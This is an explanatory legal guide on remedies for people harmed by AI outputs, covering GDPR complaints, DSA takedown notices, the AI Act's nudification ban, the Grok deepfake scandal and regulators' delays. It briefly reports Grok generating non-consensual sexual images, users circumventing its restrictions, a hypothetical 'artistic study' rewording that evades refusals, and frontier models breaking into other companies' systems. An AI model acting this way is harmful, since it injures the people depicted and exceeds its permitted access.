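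That is somewhat unfair to the DPC. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. It also went to court to stop X from using such posts to train Grok, and X then agreed to stop permanently. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into sexualised Grok images of people in Europe, according to the IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026). These steps may protect many people who never complained, but they do not decide whether a chatbot's false statement about one man breaks the GDPR. Nor has the DPC yet found Meta's or LinkedIn's AI training compliant, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

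The one-stop-shop applies to authorities, not courts, so the man can also sue in his own country. A German court ordered xAI to stop repeating a false statement that Grok posted on X about the campaign group Campact. According to Hogan Lovells, the court applied German personality rights law, which protects reputation, and required xAI to prove that the statement was true. xAI offered no proof. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries, according to *German Courts Reshape Data Protection Landscape* (2026). A lawsuit costs more than a complaint, but someone whose job is at risk may not be able to wait for the DPC.

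### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not properly told people how it used their data, and had not reported a data breach to the Garante. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

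OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the whole decision. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge held that the Garante had lost the power to decide the case when the DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its case lawfully in January, but should then have transferred it to Ireland. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

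The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and had sent Ireland only the evidence on continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and preferred a rule under which authority over a case can pass to another regulator until a final decision is made, partly to avoid two regulators claiming the same case or no regulator claiming it.

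*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, warns that it could produce the second result. The DPC may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case nobody could punish what happened when ChatGPT launched. A company facing fines in several countries could also open an EU office just before regulators issue their decisions. This seems a serious gap, and the EU's highest court may eventually have to settle the question. The gap matters less to the man described, because his complaint is about an answer the chatbot can still give today.

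### Companies with no European office

If a company has no EU establishment, the one-stop-shop does not apply and every national authority can act on its own territory. Authorities then have trouble collecting fines. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-search engine from billions of photographs that it copied from the internet without asking the people in them. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

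Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It has no European office whose assets an authority could seize, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million to Clearview's unpaid fine because the company had not shown that it had obeyed the first order. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria in October 2025.

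Authorities have had more success against local users of such services. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. A person who finds a false statement about themselves in a foreign company's chatbot should therefore check whether a European business has built the chatbot into its own product and, if so, complain about that business too. Authorities can also try to keep a product out of their country, as Italy's Garante did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

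### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's proposals of November 2025 would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The GDPR would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, although the developer would still have to weigh it against people's interests. In return, people would gain an unconditional right to object. The man would no longer have to give reasons specific to his situation, and the company could not refuse by citing compelling grounds.

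A second proposal would allow some sensitive data, such as health information, to remain in a dataset or model despite the developer's efforts to avoid it. The developer would have to remove any such data it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs. The accuracy principle would not change.

These were still proposals when Hacker assessed them in March 2026. Unless they have since become law, someone who objects to AI training should still explain in the letter why their own situation justifies the objection.

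## Getting AI-generated images and posts removed

In both the EU and the United States, a student whose classmate turned her holiday photograph into a nude image can ask the platform hosting it to take it down, even if she has no account there. US law gives the platform 48 hours to do so. EU law sets no fixed deadline but gives her more ways to challenge a refusal. The EU's AI Act has also banned many of the tools that make such images since 2 December 2026, but the ban does not remove images that have already been posted.

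### The steps under the Digital Services Act

Article 16 of the DSA requires every hosting service (one that stores content for its users) to accept notices about illegal content from "any individual or entity". The student should give the exact web address of the image, explain why it is illegal, confirm that she is reporting in good faith, and include her name and email address. If she is under 18, the image may count as child sexual abuse material. In that case, she can leave out her name, and she should send only the link because passing on a copy could be a crime.

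The DSA does not define what is illegal. *Digital Service Act in a nutshell*, a guide from Belgium's telecoms regulator, BIPT, explains that what is illegal in Belgium depends on Belgian law. The student should therefore name the law she relies on, such as a criminal ban on sexual deepfakes or her right to control the use of her image.

The platform must tell her its decision "without undue delay". It also has a legal reason to act on a clear notice. Hosts are not normally liable for what their users post, but they can lose that protection if they know about illegal content and do not remove it quickly.

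If the platform refuses, she can complain to it under Article 20. The complaint is free, she has six months to make it, and according to BIPT the platform cannot leave the decision to software alone. Under Article 21, she can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs her little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. Small companies are exempt from both articles. She can go to court at any stage.

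The last step is a complaint to the Digital Services Coordinator in her own country under Article 53. The coordinator assesses it and, where appropriate, passes it to the coordinator in the country where the platform is established. For X, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which checks whether the platform did what the DSA requires. It warns in *Digital Services Act* that it is not "an appeal body" for decisions about illegal content. A complaint that X has not answered her notice of 12 November is therefore better than one asking for the picture to be deleted.

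Croatia's coordinator, HAKOM, asks for screenshots, links, correspondence with the platform and details of earlier steps in its *Complaint form under Article 53 of the Digital Services Act*, so she should keep a record from the start. She can also authorise an organisation to send notices, challenge decisions and complain for her, according to a recital in the DSA text published by the Council of the European Union. Under another recital, national coordinators must leave a case to the Commission once it opens proceedings against a very large platform over the same conduct.

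Someone who reports an AI-generated image or post to a site can add a GDPR erasure request to the notice. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had posted a fake advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that used a woman's photographs and offered sexual services in her name. The CJEU held that the site was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement and could not rely on the liability exemption for hosts to avoid its GDPR duties. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling applies to social networks.

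### Whether someone without an account can complain

Articles 20 and 21 expressly include people who have submitted a notice, but Article 53 does not. According to Better Regulation's *Article 53 Right to lodge a complaint*, the right to complain belongs to "recipients of the service" and organisations acting for them. Article 54, on compensation, uses the same phrase. The law firm Reed Smith explains that a recipient is any person or company that uses the service. *Article 54*, an unsigned online commentary, concludes that someone who does not use a platform cannot sue under that article, even if content on the platform defames them.

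But the student probably does qualify as a recipient of the service if she opened the link and saw the picture on the platform's own page. The DSA's definition of a recipient includes people who use a service to seek information. A related definition, which platforms apply when they count their audience, covers people who have been "exposed to information" on the platform. Neither requires an account.

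Someone who has seen only a screenshot, perhaps because the picture is in a group she cannot enter, will find it harder to show that she is a recipient. Filing a notice may help. Articles 20 and 21 refer to recipients "including" those who have submitted a notice, which suggests that submitting one makes a person a recipient. The platform could reply that lawmakers added those words because such people would not otherwise count, and that they left the words out of Article 53. The first reading seems better, because under the second she could send a notice but could not complain to the regulator if the platform ignored it.

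She may be able to avoid the argument by viewing a public page without logging in. A friend who uses the platform could also complain, because Article 53 does not require the breach to have affected the complainant.

### Which AI products the DSA covers

An AI-generated image on a social network falls under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) like any other image. A very large platform with a built-in image generator must also assess and reduce the risks the generator creates.

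Standalone "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nude ones, are harder to act against. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, the DSA can apply to AI tools inside covered services, such as Grok, but not to nudification apps outside its scope. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) takes a slightly wider view, treating such sites as subject to Article 16 notices but not to the duties of very large platforms. Which view applies probably depends on what the site does. If it displays users' images in a public gallery, it hosts them, and the student can send a notice. If it only returns a file to the classmate, she may have nothing to report.

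The Digital Services Act's rules for online platforms concern "dissemination to the public", which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A chatbot's private answer to one user does not fit that definition, though a conversation published through a public link might.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the chat function does not always search the web and that it is unclear whether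 the Commission will ever designate it separately. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

The designation changes little for affected people for now. OpenAI will have to consider how ChatGPT spreads illegal content, and outside researchers will be able to request data about it. But the designation gives no one a right to have a particular answer corrected, so the man a chatbot called a thief should still use data protection law.

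### The Grok case

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to digitally undress them. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the people depicted included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and users often used ordinary photographs posted online.

The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. That description may overstate the estimate, because the group extrapolated from a sample and counted images of people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudes. The type of image affects what victims can demand, since several of the new laws cover only nudity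 and explicit sexual activity.

xAI announced technical restrictions in January 2026. In June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

That same January, the Commission began investigating under the DSA whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way, though X could argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right for the version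 of Grok that users summoned in posts on X.

The investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" for the law. X's €120 million DSA fine in late 2025 was for earlier, unrelated breaches, and the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)). That case took about two years from opening to fine, but the Commission can impose interim measures sooner if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to users.

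Other European authorities opened their own cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is examining whether X complied with the GDPR in handling Europeans' data, and does not seem to have reached a decision. Prosecutors in Paris searched X's offices there in February as part of a criminal investigation that includes the deepfakes. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X under the Online Safety Act.

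In March 2026 a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating images that undress people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, brought the case, so no individual victim had to sue. The order concerns what Grok produces in future, so a victim whose picture is already online still has to get each copy removed.

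In the United States, people depicted in the images have sued xAI, including Ashley St. Clair, the women in the California class action and the three victims whom Lieff Cabraser represents. According to Vergnolle, plaintiffs accuse the company of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails". The known rulings in St. Clair's case and the women's class action address where and when the suits should proceed, not whether xAI is liable. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

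### The AI Act's ban on nudification tools

The new ban has two parts. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular use. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under Article 5(1a) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added, a provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

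- It intends the system to produce such material.
- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A recital in the Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and letting people report abuse. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must also plan for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

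A provider would probably break the ban if its general-purpose chatbot produced nude images of real people whenever a user worded the request as an "artistic study", and the provider ignored reports of this for weeks. It probably would not break the ban if the chatbot refused almost every such request and the provider quickly closed the few gaps that users found. The student's picture alone may therefore not prove a breach, though similar reports from other victims would strengthen her complaint to the AI Office or a national authority. She has an easier case against an app advertised as a nudifier.

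The ban also does not cover every degrading image. The recital excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people that do not reveal their intimate parts. An edit that puts an adult in a bikini therefore seems to fall outside the ban, as would many of the Grok images. An organisation that uses AI professionally breaks the ban only if it sets out to make prohibited material. The ban does not apply to the classmate, who acted privately, but criminal law may. An EU directive on violence against women requires every member state except Denmark to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027.

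The ban itself does not say that victims may sue, but Recital 16 of the Omnibus leaves national remedies intact, including a person's rights to their image, privacy and dignity. A victim can therefore ask a national court for an order against whoever made or posted the picture, and perhaps against the tool's provider, even if no authority has enforced the ban. They could also use these rights against an edit that puts them in a bikini.

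Enforcement had barely begun in early December. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The only site that appeared offline was subject to Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. Pressure on these companies could matter more than fines if the sites' owners are anonymous or outside Europe.

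The details are also unsettled. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Before Parliament's final vote, one national regulator said the EU had not fully defined how the AI Office and national authorities would share enforcement (Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

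### Removal in the United States

The Take It Down Act covers websites and apps that mainly publish users' content, and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Since May 2026 they have had to offer a way to request removal. The person depicted, or someone authorised to act for her, must sign the request, identify the image, say in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about.

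A person does not need an account to make a request, because the right belongs to whoever is in the picture. The Act also does not seem to limit requests to people in the United States, so a student in Europe could send one to an American platform along with her DSA notice.

If the platform ignores her, the student can report the platform to the FTC but cannot sue under the Act. The Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would probably not cover the picture that St. Clair says put her in a bikini at 14. The Act also does not stop the tool that made the image. Because the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, the student has a reason to report her classmate to the police.

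Critics of the Act worry that platforms will delete lawful material because checking a request within 48 hours is difficult. Platforms also have little reason to refuse a request, since the Act protects them from liability for good-faith removals. This helps the student, but the same procedure could help a politician suppress a genuine photograph.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of fabricated intimate images sue the people responsible. A federal law already allows lawsuits over intimate images shared without consent, but it is unclear whether it covers fabricated ones. The bill would settle this and let victims claim $150,000 without proving how much money they lost, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it in January 2026 during the Grok scandal, but it does not appear to have become law. If the House does not pass it before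 the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can use it | Time allowed | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the host (DSA Art. 16) | Anyone | No fixed limit | Small or anonymous sites may ignore it |
| Complaint to the platform (DSA Art. 20) | Anyone who sent a notice | No fixed limit | Small platforms are exempt |
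| Dispute settlement (DSA Art. 21) | Anyone who sent a notice | 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases | The decision does not bind the platform |
| Digital Services Coordinator (DSA Art. 53) | Recipients of the service | No fixed limit | It reviews the platform's conduct, not the picture |
| AI Act complaint about the tool | Anyone | No fixed limit | It does not remove the picture |
| Take It Down Act request | The person depicted | 48 hours | Only the FTC can enforce it |

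The American route is the fastest in law, but a deadline helps only if the site's owner fears the regulator. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to do more before victims have to report anything. In September 2026 they searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that one in six female members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That figure includes pages that only link to a nudifier app and search results for content that is no longer online. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were live on the sites.

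Most such sites are small, and many are registered or hosted outside the EU. If a site ignores the student's notice, she can send the same notice to the company that hosts the site. She should also ask search engines to remove the page from results for her name, and check that they do. Shultz and colleagues found that Google still returned results from one deepfake site nearly four months after authorities had seized it.

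To prevent new copies, she can use StopNCII or, if she was under 18 in the picture, Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Both create a digital fingerprint of the image on her device. Participating platforms use the fingerprint to find and block matches, so she doesn't have to send them the picture.

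## What regulators do with complaints, and how to challenge inaction

European data protection authorities fine few of the organisations people complain about, and contested cases often take years. If an authority ignores a complaint, the GDPR lets the complainant take the authority to court after three months. The AI Act contains no equivalent right. Someone whose AI Act complaint goes unanswered has to rely on national law if a national authority is responsible, or on the European Ombudsman if the AI Office is responsible.

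### How ready the AI Act authorities are

Member states had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 countries were on the official list of contact points in March 2026. In spring, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. By 17 June, nine countries had named both authorities the Act requires, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

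By contrast, CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every member state has notified its authorities. The law firm is probably counting existing product regulators, which will supervise AI in the products they already check. Those regulators do not help a job applicant whose country has not decided who supervises hiring software. She can ask the ministry preparing the national law where to send her complaint. The Commission can take a country to court for the delay, but that would not get her complaint handled.

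The AI Office has few specialists. In July 2026, 36 people worked in its unit for evaluating the most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from late September that put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. The Office may have to divide its attention between a complaint about one student's picture and investigations into frontier models that broke into other companies' systems. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

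### What happens to GDPR complaints

Data protection authorities have a much longer record. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated from official statistics that 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, counting both complaints and the authorities' own investigations. The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, and was 0.26% in Ireland. In 2022, Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines.

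Some authorities prefer to guide companies towards compliance and save fines for demonstrable harm or the worst breaches, according to Compliance Week's *'Measured approach' or light-handed GPDR*. In its evaluation of the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023) also pointed to the growing number and complexity of complaints. In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines relate to authorities' other powers, which may make practice more consistent.

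Regulators' workload has grown. Spain's authority received 30,931 complaints in 2025, 64% more than the year before (Teiss' *Spanish data watchdog imposed €20 million in data breach fines in 2025*). Ireland's received 16,160 new cases, up 45%, and concluded 11,734 (Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*). noyb doubts that money is the main problem, because the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines.

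The fine rate is a poor measure of what complainants get. The man a chatbot called a thief mainly wants the accusation to stop, and an authority can achieve that with an order or an agreement. Companies have also overturned or are still challenging 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines imposed over eight years, according to PPC Land. But fines seem to influence companies that were not fined. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said fines against other organisations would affect their own company's compliance.

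Delay is probably the bigger problem for complainants. On 27 October 2026, noyb listed 408 of its 890 cases as pending. That month, Norway's authority fined Microsoft's advertising company Xandr €8.5 million over a complaint from 2020, and Berlin's authority decided complaints from 2023 about political parties' targeted advertising. Austrian law gives the authority six months to decide a complaint, but according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, three years is not unusual, even for a complaint about an illegal cookie banner. noyb's complaints are often against large companies and involve disputed points of law, so a simpler complaint may move faster.

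Under the DSA, each Digital Services Coordinator must publish a yearly report on how many complaints it received and what it did with them. The student can use her coordinator's report to see how often it forwards complaints abroad and whether those complaints had any result. Adding up the national figures could count some complaints twice, because a complaint that Austria forwards to Ireland may appear in both countries' reports.

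### Suing a data protection authority

Article 78 of the GDPR lets a complainant challenge an authority's binding decision about her, including a rejection of her complaint. It also lets her sue if the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not tell her about its progress or outcome within three months. She has to sue in the authority's country.

An authority can keep a complainant informed by sending her a short update every three months. To challenge its inaction in court, she would then have to show that it was not really handling the complaint, for example because it had never contacted the company. If she wins, the court will usually order the authority to act, but that does not guarantee the result she wants. If the authority rejects her complaint, she normally has one month to go to court in Germany and four weeks in Austria.

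The second SCHUFA judgment (C-26/22 and C-64/22) concerned how closely a court must check such a rejection. The CJEU issued it in December 2023, on the same day as its ruling on credit scores. A court in Germany had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. This information stayed in the public insolvency register for six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years. Hesse's data protection authority rejected their complaints. It argued that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check only whether the authority had looked into the matter and told the complainants the result.

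The CJEU disagreed, holding that authorities must examine complaints with all due diligence and that courts must be able to review the substance of their decisions in full. It also ruled that SCHUFA could not keep the information longer than the public register did. So if an authority accepts a chatbot company's argument that a general warning excuses false accusations, the accused man can ask a court to decide whether that is right.

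A complainant cannot normally force a data protection authority to impose a fine. In *Land Hessen* (C-768/21), a savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The Hesse authority took no action against the bank, and the customer sued to make the authority fine it. In September 2024, the CJEU held that an authority does not have to use its corrective powers if this is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to remedy the breach and ensure compliance. In exceptional cases, it may take no corrective action if the organisation has already ended the breach and made sure that it will not happen again.

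A company that has put a filter on its chatbot will probably cite this ruling. The man should therefore repeat his tests and send the authority any new false answers, because they would show that the breach has not ended.

Authorities cannot turn people away just for complaining often. Austria's authority refused to deal with someone who had filed 77 complaints in about 20 months. In January 2025, the CJEU held that the number alone did not make the complaints excessive and that the authority had to show an abusive intention (C-416/23). The ruling helps people who have to complain about several chatbots repeating the same accusation.

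It is less clear whom to sue once a complaint has gone to the lead authority in another country, often Ireland. The authority that received the complaint must keep the complainant informed, so she has a good case against that authority in her own country if nobody tells her anything. But a court in Vienna cannot order the Irish authority to finish its investigation. She would probably have to sue in Ireland to get that order.

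A complainant's own data protection authority can also put pressure on the authority handling the complaint. McCann FitzGerald explain that the Austrian authority disputed the Belgian authority's dismissal of a noyb-backed complaint about cookie banners, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) then overruled the Belgian authority.

### New deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases

A new regulation on GDPR procedure, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, will apply from 2 April 2027. In cross-border cases, the lead authority will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, and up to 12 months more if the case is complex. A shorter procedure for simple cases has a 12-month limit. The regulation also standardises what a complaint must contain and lets complainants comment before an authority rejects their complaint.

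If a company has already fixed the problem, an authority will be able to close the case early unless the complainant objects in time. She should check any letter about closing the case to see whether the company has fixed the chatbot or only promised to.

The new deadlines will probably do little for people who complain before April 2027. People who complain later may still wait longer than 15 months, because other authorities can object to the proposed decision and the company can appeal. But a fixed deadline should make it easier to argue in court that an authority has taken too long.

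### National courts and the AI Act

The argument that Hesse's authority lost under the GDPR describes Article 85 of the AI Act quite well. A market surveillance authority only has to take complaints into account. A complainant who hears nothing therefore needs a right to sue under national law, and the rules vary:

- In Germany, a person can generally sue if an authority has not decided her application after three months without good reason. She must show that the authority may have violated a right of her own.
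- In the Netherlands, someone with a direct personal interest can ask an authority to enforce the law. It normally has eight weeks to decide, and if it ignores a formal reminder it may owe her a small daily penalty.
- In France, two months of silence often counts as a refusal, which she can challenge in an administrative court.

The hardest part of challenging inaction is likely to be showing a personal right or interest. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated, but the person complaining must first identify such a right. The mortgage applicant can point to Article 86, if it applies to her bank's system. The student can point to the ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes, because a recital in the Digital Omnibus on AI says the ban is needed to protect women, children and other individuals.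 A charity that complains about missing machine-readable marks has a weaker case.

Two older CJEU rulings on failures by authorities reached different results. In *Janecek* (2008), a Munich resident exposed to air pollution could compel the authorities to draw up the action plan that EU law required. In *Peter Paul* (2004), people who had lost savings in a failed German bank could not claim compensation for poor supervision, because EU banking rules did not give depositors a right to supervision in their interest.

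Article 85 seems closer to *Peter Paul*, because it lets the authority decide what to do with a complaint. The student could still argue that the authority has not taken her complaint "into account" if it never opened her letter. A court might order the authority to consider her complaint, but is unlikely to order it to act against the company.

### What the AI Office's procedural rules give complainants

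The rules on AI Office investigations mainly protect the companies under investigation. For example, in cases about AI systems, *Article 75d* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives only those companies a right to see the file.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets more detailed rules for cases about general-purpose models. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the AI Office must let that provider comment before closing the case without a decision against the developer. A victim whose evidence prompted the case has no equivalent right.

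A person who voluntarily sends the AI Office documents for such a case also agrees that the Office may share them with the company's side after issuing preliminary findings. The company receives copies with confidential information removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the full versions but must not pass them on to the company. In exceptional cases, the AI Office can withhold a document from these lawyers and experts too.

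The sender should therefore mark anything confidential, such as her address or an intimate picture, and explain why. Attaching a redacted copy helps. If the AI Office disagrees that something is confidential, she may have only one week to object.

While these rules were still a draft, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, proposed keeping complainants' identities confidential by default (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The AI Office would have to weigh the interests involved and give reasons before revealing a name. The institute was mainly worried about small companies, whose model suppliers could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. It also wanted civil society groups and independent researchers to be able to submit evidence formally, and the AI Office to publish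 summaries of its evaluations. The final rules include none of these proposals.

Under the institute's proposal, the AI Office could still disclose a name when it had good reason. That allowed for the fact that a company facing a large fine needs to be able to test the evidence against it, which sometimes means knowing who took a screenshot.

The Commission published a second draft on 12 October 2026, this time for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as chatbots whose provider also made the model. It covers access to the file, business secrets and time limits for fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Future of Life Institute again asked for stronger protection of outsiders who supply information in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission planned to adopt the rules by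 the end of 2026. The student's complaint about an image tool could fall under them, so she should check the final version before sending anything sensitive.

### Suing the Commission over the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so national courts cannot review what it does. A complainant would have to go to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, where she needs a lawyer and may have to pay the Commission's costs if she loses.

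Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives people two months to challenge an EU decision. If the decision is not addressed to the person challenging it, it must normally concern them "directly and individually". Since the *Plaumann* case of 1963, individual concern has meant that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. A student harmed by an image tool would find this hard to show, since the tool may have harmed thousands of others in the same way. The Commission could also argue that a letter declining to investigate has no legal effect and is not a decision.

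Before suing the Commission for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU, a complainant must formally call on it to act. If it has not stated its position within two months, she has two more months to sue. But a letter refusing to investigate usually ends this route, because it counts as a stated position. She would also have to show that the Commission had a duty to adopt a measure addressed to her or of direct and individual concern to her, and the AI Act does not require the AI Office to issue decisions to complainants.

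The EU courts have rejected similar cases for decades. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a banana trader could not sue the Commission for failing to take France to court, because the Commission was free to decide whether to do so. In *max.mobil* (2005), an Austrian mobile phone company could not challenge a letter in which the Commission declined to act on part of the company's complaint against Austria.

Complainants have stronger rights in competition law, where those with a legitimate interest can obtain a reasoned rejection and challenge it in court. Lawmakers could have given AI Act complainants the same right. A downstream provider may already have a chance of bringing a challenge, because it can argue that its right to comment before the AI Office closes a case distinguishes it from other companies. That argument is untested and would not help if the Office never opened proceedings.

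### The Ombudsman and requests for documents

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, such as unjustified delay or failure to answer letters. Any EU citizen or resident can complain for free. Someone with a complaint about the AI Office must contact the Office first, and must complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning of the problem. The Ombudsman cannot investigate national authorities or order the AI Office to open a case, but a recommendation may still get the person a reply and an explanation.

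Ombudsman inquiries can also change how the Commission works. In 2022, the Ombudsman looked into a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the Commission was not properly monitoring how Ireland enforced the GDPR. The Commission later agreed to collect regular overviews of large cross-border investigations from national data protection authorities.

EU citizens and residents can also request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. It will probably refuse to release the file of an open investigation, but it has less reason to withhold complaint statistics or internal instructions for handling complaints. A requester who asks it to reconsider and is refused again can challenge that refusal in the General Court. The requester avoids the usual problem with standing because the refusal is addressed to them.

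### One complaint under three laws

Suppose a social network based in Ireland has an image generator built on its own model, and the student's classmate used it to make and post the picture of her. The network ignored her notice. On 7 December 2026 she complains to her data protection authority about the use of her photograph, to her Digital Services Coordinator about the ignored notice, and to the AI Office about the generator's missing safeguards.

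| Date | GDPR | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Her authority probably sends the case to Ireland | Her coordinator assesses the complaint and may send it to Ireland | The AI Office gives her a reference number |
| 7 March 2027 | She can sue if she has heard nothing | No deadline | No deadline |
| If her national authority makes a formal request in March | No fixed deadline for a final decision | Ireland must normally reply to her coordinator by May | The AI Office must tell national authorities by July whether it will act |
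| December 2028 | A decision is possible, but a longer wait would not be unusual | A decision is possible, but the law does not require one by then | Her time for complaining to the Ombudsman about early delays may be running out |
| December 2031 | National time limits for fines vary | National time limits for fines vary | Under the October draft, the time for a fine may run out unless an investigation has restarted it |

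The October draft would give the AI Office five years to fine a company. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten. For a continuing breach, the period would probably start only when the breach ends. The student may have left university by then, so she should not wait for any of these cases before trying to get the picture removed.

### Signs that a complaint has stalled

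A stalled complaint can look much like one an official is working on. The complainant should keep a log of every letter and ask specific questions, because vague answers to them are useful evidence later.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| No acknowledgement after two weeks | Send the complaint again with proof of the first attempt, and ask for a file number |
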